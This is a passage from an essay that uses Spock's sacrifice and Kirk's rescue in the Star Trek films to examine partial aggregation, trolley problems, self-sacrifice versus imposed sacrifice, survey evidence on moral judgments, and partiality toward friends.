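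Some versions of partial aggregation now weigh the death in A against the five limbs in B, and conclude that the limbs outweigh the death. They then weigh the remaining thousand fingers in B against the hundred limbs in A, and conclude that the fingers outweigh the limbs. On these versions, help should switch to B, even though A has just received twenty times as many new patients as B. Hart agrees that this is absurd and rejects any version that leads to it.

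He thinks a different problem is unavoidable. Partial aggregation favors five people losing limbs over one dying patient, and a thousand people losing fingers over a hundred facing paraplegia. But suppose the hospital merges the wards, so that it must help either the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia, or everyone else. To avoid another absurd switch, the hospital must now help the dying patient and the hundred, though neither would have been favored separately. This is less surprising when the groups are paired differently, because partial aggregation favors the dying patient over the thousand losing fingers, and the hundred facing paraplegia over the five losing limbs.

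Hart accepts this but denies that it defeats his view. A soccer captain can pick the better player for every position and still lose to a side that plays well together, so combining winners doesn't always produce a winner. His defense is reasonable, because on this view a claim's standing depends on the claims it competes with, and merging the wards changes those. Simple addition avoids the problem, but at Hart's rates, where one death equals eight lost fingers, it implies that saving nine fingers would outweigh saving a life.

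*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises a different objection to the compromise. Suppose an opera starts a few minutes late for an unimaginably large audience. If that is terrible in itself, our intuitions about small harms are unreliable, and partial aggregation loses much of its support. If it is trivial even at that scale, then perhaps harms to different people never add up at all. Parfit had left room for a third answer, that the most urgent claim need not belong to the side facing the worse outcome. But anyone who gives that answer still has to explain why the delay seems so unimportant. The debate continues, and *Philosophical Studies* is inviting papers on partial aggregation until July 2027. The first topic listed in its call for papers is whether the view is consistent.

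### Judgments in nine societies

Whatever the logical problems with partial aggregation, many people share the intuitions behind it, according to three experiments with 383 participants in total that Kneer and Viehoff report in *Partial Aggregation*.

In *The Needs of the Many Do Not Outweigh the Needs of the Few*, Sheskin, Chevallier and colleagues (2018) asked people in Bali, Costa Rica, France, Guatemala, Japan, Madagascar, Mongolia, Serbia and the United States to judge sacrifices for the good of a group, both their own and those that would fall on a third party. Answers to most of the questions varied somewhat from place to place, but two judgments were common to all of them. The first was that people should do what is best for overall welfare when individuals are in equivalent situations. The second was that some kinds of harm to individuals can override the welfare of the group.

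The title fits only the second of those findings. The first supports the maxim in cases like Spock's, since everyone on the Enterprise faces the same death. Because these judgments appeared in nine societies, they are unlikely to be just a habit of rich Western countries, where most earlier research took place. They could still be wrong, since people everywhere may be bad at imagining large numbers.

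### The choice aboard the Enterprise

Spock's death is a much easier case than any of these. Suppose N people are aboard, including Spock. The last two rows of the table describe changes to the plot.

| What happens | Spock | The others | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one repairs the engines | Dies | All die | N |
| Spock repairs them | Dies | All live | 1 |
| Spock escapes alone | Lives | All die | N − 1 |
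| Someone else repairs them | Lives | All but one live | 1 |

In the film, Spock dies whether he goes into the chamber or not. His repair is close to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. He loses up to three minutes of life and probably dies more painfully, but everyone else survives.

Taurek can approve of this without adding anything up. Muñoz argues that Taurek should accept Pareto improvements in rescues like these, because anyone who cares about the people who gain will want the change, and no one loses by it. Taurek limited his argument to choices between entirely separate groups, whereas Spock belongs to the many who will otherwise die. Spock does lose the minutes he had left, but this isn't much of a problem, because it is a smaller loss than the life of any single cadet. He would still have a very good reason to go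 in if that cadet were the only other person aboard, so the case for saving the others doesn't depend on how many there are.

The objection would matter more if Spock could have escaped alone in a shuttle. Then he would be giving up the rest of his life to make the repair, and he would have to choose between his own survival and everyone else's. A utilitarian would tell him to stay. Partial aggregation also favors the crew, at least from an outsider's point of view, because every claim is a claim to life and all of them count. Parfit could agree that the crew's survival was the better outcome and still allow Spock to save himself. Taurek would compare Spock to David, who keeps his own drug, but Taurek makes an exception for special obligations, and a Starfleet officer presumably has some toward his cadets.

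If another crew member could have done the repair, sending either that person or Spock would still be far better than letting the ship explode. But the maxim wouldn't determine who should go, since one person dies and N − 1 live in both cases. The number of deaths would differ if the job took either Spock alone or two cadets working together. Anyone who counts lives would then send Spock, but Taurek would flip a coin if the choice were his and he had no special duty to any of them.

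Aboard a ship, though, Taurek might accept a rule for saving as many people as possible. He discusses a Coast Guard captain who can reach either a crowded end of a volcanic island or a nearly empty one. He says the captain may have a duty to head for the crowd if the islanders agreed to that policy before any of them knew where they would be. The policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue. A crew could agree to minimize deaths for the same reason, if nobody knew who would have to go into the chamber. If the job would always fall to an engineer, the engineers could object, just as Taurek expects the few people who live at the nearly empty end of the island to object.

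## Who chooses the sacrifice, and for whom

Spock chooses to enter the chamber and sacrifices his own life. People who quote the maxim in policy arguments usually have someone else's sacrifice in mind. Philanthropy Daily, a website about charitable giving, objected after Nimoy's death, writing that what justifies one heroic act "doesn't make for a general guide to public policy." If that is right, viewers mistake their admiration of Spock's generosity for agreement with the maxim.

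### The colonists and Valkris

Star Trek had already applied the same reasoning to other people's lives in "Operation: Annihilate!", a 1967 episode of the original series. Parasites have infested a colony and threaten to spread across the galaxy, and Spock suggests that the colonists may have to die to stop them. McCoy sneers, "If killing five saves ten it's a bargain. Is that your simple logic?"

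In *Spock the Impaler*, the science fiction novelist Peter Watts contrasts a scene from a 1967 episode with the film. He thinks Spock's logic in the episode was unassailable, but the writers invited viewers to reject it and then found a way to spare the colonists. Fifteen years later, audiences loved the same idea when Spock put it more gently.

Watts sides with Spock both times. He asks why a researcher who knowingly killed some of her subjects to cure lung cancer would count as a serial killer, when nobody has ever faced a murder charge for selling cigarettes, which killed an estimated 100 million people in the twentieth century. He answers that people are squeamish about killing at close range, which he calls cowardice. He ends with a surgeon who could save five transplant patients by cutting up a healthy visitor, and imagines that Spock has already started. One of his readers replied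 that the key point was self-sacrifice, since Spock walked into the chamber voluntarily, and that nobody objects when a soldier throws himself on a grenade.

*Star Trek III* includes a death that falls between these two cases. In Trek Report's summary of the film, Valkris, the Klingon agent who obtains the Genesis data for Kruge, tells him that she has watched the recording. Kruge says "that's too bad," promises that she will be remembered with honor, and destroys the ship she is on. The writer John Hansen contrasts her death for the state with Spock's. Valkris accepts her fate calmly, so in a sense she consents, but Kruge has chosen both the victim and the cause, and she learns of his decision too late to change it. He also kills the smugglers flying the ship, who did not consent. Someone applying only the maxim would ask whether the Klingons needed secrecy more than these people needed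 their lives, and would ignore the difference between Valkris and the smugglers.

### Thomson's bystander

The year that episode aired, the philosopher Philippa Foot published an example about the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer toward five people or toward one. Most people think he may steer toward the one, but that Watts's surgeon may not operate. Foot argued that the driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible, but the surgeon would be killing one person when he could merely let five die.

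Judith Jarvis Thomson then imagined a bystander who could throw a switch to send the trolley toward a single workman. If the bystander does nothing, he only lets the five die, just as the surgeon would. Yet most people think it is permissible for him to throw the switch, which seems to refute Foot's explanation.

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes Thomson's example, in which the bystander can save five people by switching the trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman or onto a third track where he himself is standing. Thomson thinks he may not kill the workman when he could save the five by sacrificing himself. But she thinks morality doesn't require him to die for five strangers, so if he is unwilling to, he must leave the switch alone and let them die.

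Thomson then removes the third track. If the bystander wouldn't have given his own life, he can't decently make the workman give his. If he would have, he still doesn't have the workman's consent, and since he is allowed to do nothing, he should do nothing. If the second half of this argument is right, Spock's willingness to die doesn't earn him the right to demand as much of others.

In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) objects that a person can be in no position to do something and still be right to do it. Someone who wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five lives would be a hypocrite to blacken another person's toenail to save them, but he should do it anyway. A coward who turns the trolley onto the workman shows a flaw in his character, but letting all five die would show a worse one. Shaver also points out that most people approve of throwing the switch even though they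 know the workman hasn't agreed to it.

Shaver also considers a version of the principle that ignores what the bystander is willing to do. On this version, the bystander may harm someone else only if morality would have required him to accept the same harm himself. This permits the blackened toenail, but it protects the workman only if the bystander isn't required to die for the five. Utilitarians think he is required to if that would produce the most well-being, so they can accept the principle and still allow him to kill the workman.

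The more direct utilitarian reply is that the workman loses just as much whoever makes the choice. *Sacrificing Oneself or Another* (Bahník, Efendic and Vranka, 2020) explains that for a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, sacrificing oneself and sacrificing someone else are equivalent when the same number of people live and die. Consent can still matter indirectly. People usually know better than others what they can bear to lose, and, as some of Watts's readers pointed out, patients would avoid hospitals if surgeons might sacrifice them. These are good reasons for a general rule against imposed sacrifice, but they have less force against a single killing that nobody will ever discover, which most people also think is wrong.

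*Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (2013) gives a reason that doesn't depend on discovery, which is that it is wrong to decide for someone, without any form of consent, when that person is able to decide. The paper exempts the bystander at the switch, but an officer who pushed an unwilling engineer into the radiation would be doing this, even if the engineer had only three minutes to live. I doubt many people would conclude that the officer should let the ship explode instead. They could still think that he had wronged the engineer, whereas nobody has wronged Spock.

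### Survey answers about dying for strangers

Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser tested Thomson's three-track case on the public in a study published in 2011. Di Nucci's *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* reproduces the question and results. Visitors to an online test read about Jesse, who sees an empty boxcar rolling toward five people. Jesse can send it to the right, where it will kill one person, or to the left, where Jesse's foot is stuck in the track. Another version replaced "Jesse" with "you."

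| What should happen? | Jesse decides | You decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the one person on the right | 43% | 48% |
| Sacrifice oneself | 38% | 33.7% |
| Do nothing | 18.7% | 18.2% |

Huebner and Hauser concluded that Thomson's intuition conflicted sharply with common sense, because more than two-fifths of people chose the option she thought unacceptable. But over a third said that a person should give up their own life for five strangers, which is far more than Thomson thinks morality demands.

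Di Nucci thinks they should also have asked whether the three-track case changes people's answers to the original one, because Thomson argues that it should. He surveyed 152 people. Of the 45 who saw the original case first, 67 percent said they should throw the switch. Of the 75 who first answered the version with self-sacrifice, only 39 percent said so about the original. To check whether having a third option was enough to explain the difference, he first gave another 32 people a case with a stranger on each side track, and 56 percent of them then said they should throw the switch in the original.

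Di Nucci takes this as support for Thomson. The drop from 67 to 39 percent is large, but the control group is too small to show that self-sacrifice caused it. Comparing 39 percent of 75 people with 56 percent of 32 gives a p-value of about 0.09 on a standard chi-square test, so that gap could well be chance. His respondents also differed from Huebner and Hauser's. Given the same wording, half of those who saw the self-sacrifice version first chose to do nothing. Even a clear result would show only that the three-track case changes people's minds, and it might do so by misleading them.

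People seem to see a moral difference between sacrificing themselves and sacrificing someone else, but whether their answers show it also depends on how the question is worded. Huebner and Hauser asked what someone *should* do. Bahník and colleagues found in their first two experiments that people asked this question approved equally of both sacrifices, while people asked whether the act would be *wrong* were more likely to condemn sacrificing someone else. A third experiment also asked whether the act would be *right*, and answers to that question showed no preference for self-sacrifice.

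It also depends on how the victim dies. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate several such rescues from 1 to 6. When the death was a side effect of flipping a switch, the students rated killing another person (3.98) about as highly as dying themselves (3.87). In cases like pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they rated killing another person (3.31) lower than dying themselves (3.78). This fits the suspicion that Spock's free choice makes the maxim more attractive, at least compared with killing someone else directly.

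### Harming some and caring about everyone

The trolley cases test whether people will accept harm to one person for the sake of others, but accepting such harm is only part of what utilitarians believe. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure two attitudes separately. "Instrumental harm" is a willingness to harm innocent people when this does more good overall, and "impartial beneficence" is an equal concern for everyone's well-being, including that of distant strangers.

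People rate the scale's nine statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* lists several of them. Four statements are about instrumental harm, including one that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five are about impartial beneficence, including one that a person must sacrifice his own leg in an emergency if that is the only way to save another person's life.

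Kahane and colleagues found that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were independent attitudes among the general public but closely associated among moral philosophers. People with more empathic concern scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, which was associated with mild psychopathic traits. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that answers to trolley problems are associated with instrumental harm scores but not reliably with impartial beneficence scores. A person can therefore give the "utilitarian" answer to a trolley problem without caring much about strangers.

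The Spock of 1967 accepts instrumental harm when he contemplates killing the colonists. In the engine room he shows almost none of this, since the worst he does to anyone else is knock McCoy out. Kahane and colleagues warn against inferring impartial beneficence from self-sacrifice, because people who die for their family, country or religious group are favoring their own side. Sachdeva and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Spaniards approved more of dying to save other Spaniards than of dying to save Americans. Spock dies for his own ship, and some of his last words are about his friendship with Kirk.

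*The Voyage Home* gives better evidence of Spock's impartiality, because there he sticks to his axiom even though it implies that his friends shouldn't have rescued him. His death is just as consistent with ordinary loyalty as with impartiality, so someone can admire it and still reject both halves of utilitarianism.

### What Kirk's rescue cost

When Kirk sets out to save McCoy's life and bring peace to Spock, he is risking his own career, his officers' careers and a ship that Starfleet has already decided to retire. Death is much worse than losing a career, so a utilitarian weighing these needs might well have told him to go. By talking only about "the needs of the one," Kirk leaves out the best utilitarian argument for what he did.

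The final tally is harder to judge. Spock, McCoy and Saavik live. David dies, as do Kruge and all but one of his crew, and a consistent utilitarian has to count the Klingons too. Counting only these people, the mission led to more deaths than it prevented. But Kruge wanted Genesis as a weapon, and stopping him may have saved a great many people. Kirk knew nothing about Kruge when he set out, so he could not have weighed either the deaths or this benefit in his decision.

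David might have died even if Kirk had stayed home. Kruge reached the planet independently and had already destroyed David's ship, and the planet was hours from breaking apart. But Kruge ordered the killing to pressure Kirk. In *Star Trek Sundays*, Lack complains that the film can't deal with what it means for Kirk to lose his son while saving Spock, or with how Spock would feel about it. That seems fair. Sarek mentions David, but Kirk replies by talking about his own soul, and Spock never brings David up.

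Kirk does better on the question of who chose the sacrifice. His officers volunteered, and David threw himself at the guard to save Saavik, a choice as free as Spock's. The boarding party died attacking Kirk's ship. Kirk broke the law, but he didn't choose an innocent person to die for Spock, so Thomson's objection to the bystander doesn't apply to him.

### Kirk's duty to a friend

The reversal makes more sense as a claim about what Kirk owed to Spock than as a general rule. Epsicokhan (2002), in *Jammer's Review*, quotes a line from just before it: "You would've done the same for me." Kirk has this reason because of their history, and a stranger in Starfleet wouldn't share it. If this is what he means, he can accept that the needs of the many are greater and still say that a friend's needs have a special claim on him.

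The case for this kind of partiality begins with friendship, since someone who would abandon you whenever a stranger needed help slightly more wouldn't be much of a friend. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, Williams said, he has had "one thought too many." Particular acts can also create special duties. Kirk has sworn an oath to Sarek and is alive only because Spock died for him.

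Many people judge a sacrifice partly by who is sacrificed. In their second study, Sachdeva and colleagues asked 422 people, mostly in Iran, to rate sacrifices on a scale from −3 to 3. Sacrificing oneself averaged 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14, and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. If only the number of deaths mattered, sacrificing a relative should have scored the same as sacrificing a stranger.

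Some utilitarians reject the intuition. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a fire in which one could rescue either the great writer Archbishop Fénelon or his chambermaid, and argued for saving Fénelon even if the chambermaid were one's own mother. Others say utilitarians have good reason to encourage loyalty. Friends know each other's needs, and hardly anyone could sustain a friendship while constantly checking whether the time would do more good elsewhere. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist should therefore be willing to develop deep attachments, even knowing that they will sometimes lead him to act wrongly. On that view, it could be good that Kirk is the sort of man who goes back for Spock, even if going back was a mistake.

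Defenders of partiality will object that Kirk should save Spock for Spock's sake, not because friendship is useful to society. Railton could agree about the motive, since he is explaining why it is a good one to have. The two sides disagree about cases in which loyalty does more harm than good, where a partialist can say that Kirk was right to be loyal but a utilitarian can only excuse him.

But partiality must have limits, and the rescue of Chekov in *The Voyage Home* is a much harder test of them than the rescue of Spock. Everyone on Earth will die if the crew fails to bring back the whales. Suppose eight billion people live there, and stopping at the hospital raises the chance of failure by one in a million. Rescuing one friend then carries an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and nobody on Earth has volunteered for that risk. Kirk can reasonably give up his own career for a friend, but it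 is much harder to see how friendship could entitle him to risk everyone else's life.

### The egoist reading

Armstrong thinks this discussion wrongly assumes a sacrifice, because neither Spock nor Kirk gives up something he values more for something he values less. Spock would die with the ship anyway, so he loses little by repairing the engines. The repair also protects his friends and honors a commitment he freely made as a Starfleet officer, so it best serves his own interests. Kirk goes after Spock because a dear friend is worth the risk to him.

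Armstrong is right that Spock has little to lose, but his reading of Spock as an egoist depends on that. If Spock could escape in a shuttle, an egoist would have to tell him to leave, unless he would rather die than live without his friends. If that preference makes his death self-interested, then any sacrifice that someone wants badly enough to make is also self-interested, and calling Spock an egoist no longer distinguishes him from an altruist.

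Kirk's case is harder for the theory to explain. Armstrong says we need friendships for their "intellectual, psychological, and material benefits," but when Kirk sets out, he thinks Spock is dead and so can't provide any. He could still hope to save McCoy, whom he also values, but that doesn't explain why he wants peace for Spock. Armstrong also never mentions David, whose death makes it much harder to argue that Kirk gained more than he lost.

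The best evidence for the egoist reading is Kirk's remark that he would have lost his soul if he had stayed home. Perhaps he went because he couldn't have lived with himself otherwise. But he would have felt that way only because he already believed he owed it to Spock to go.
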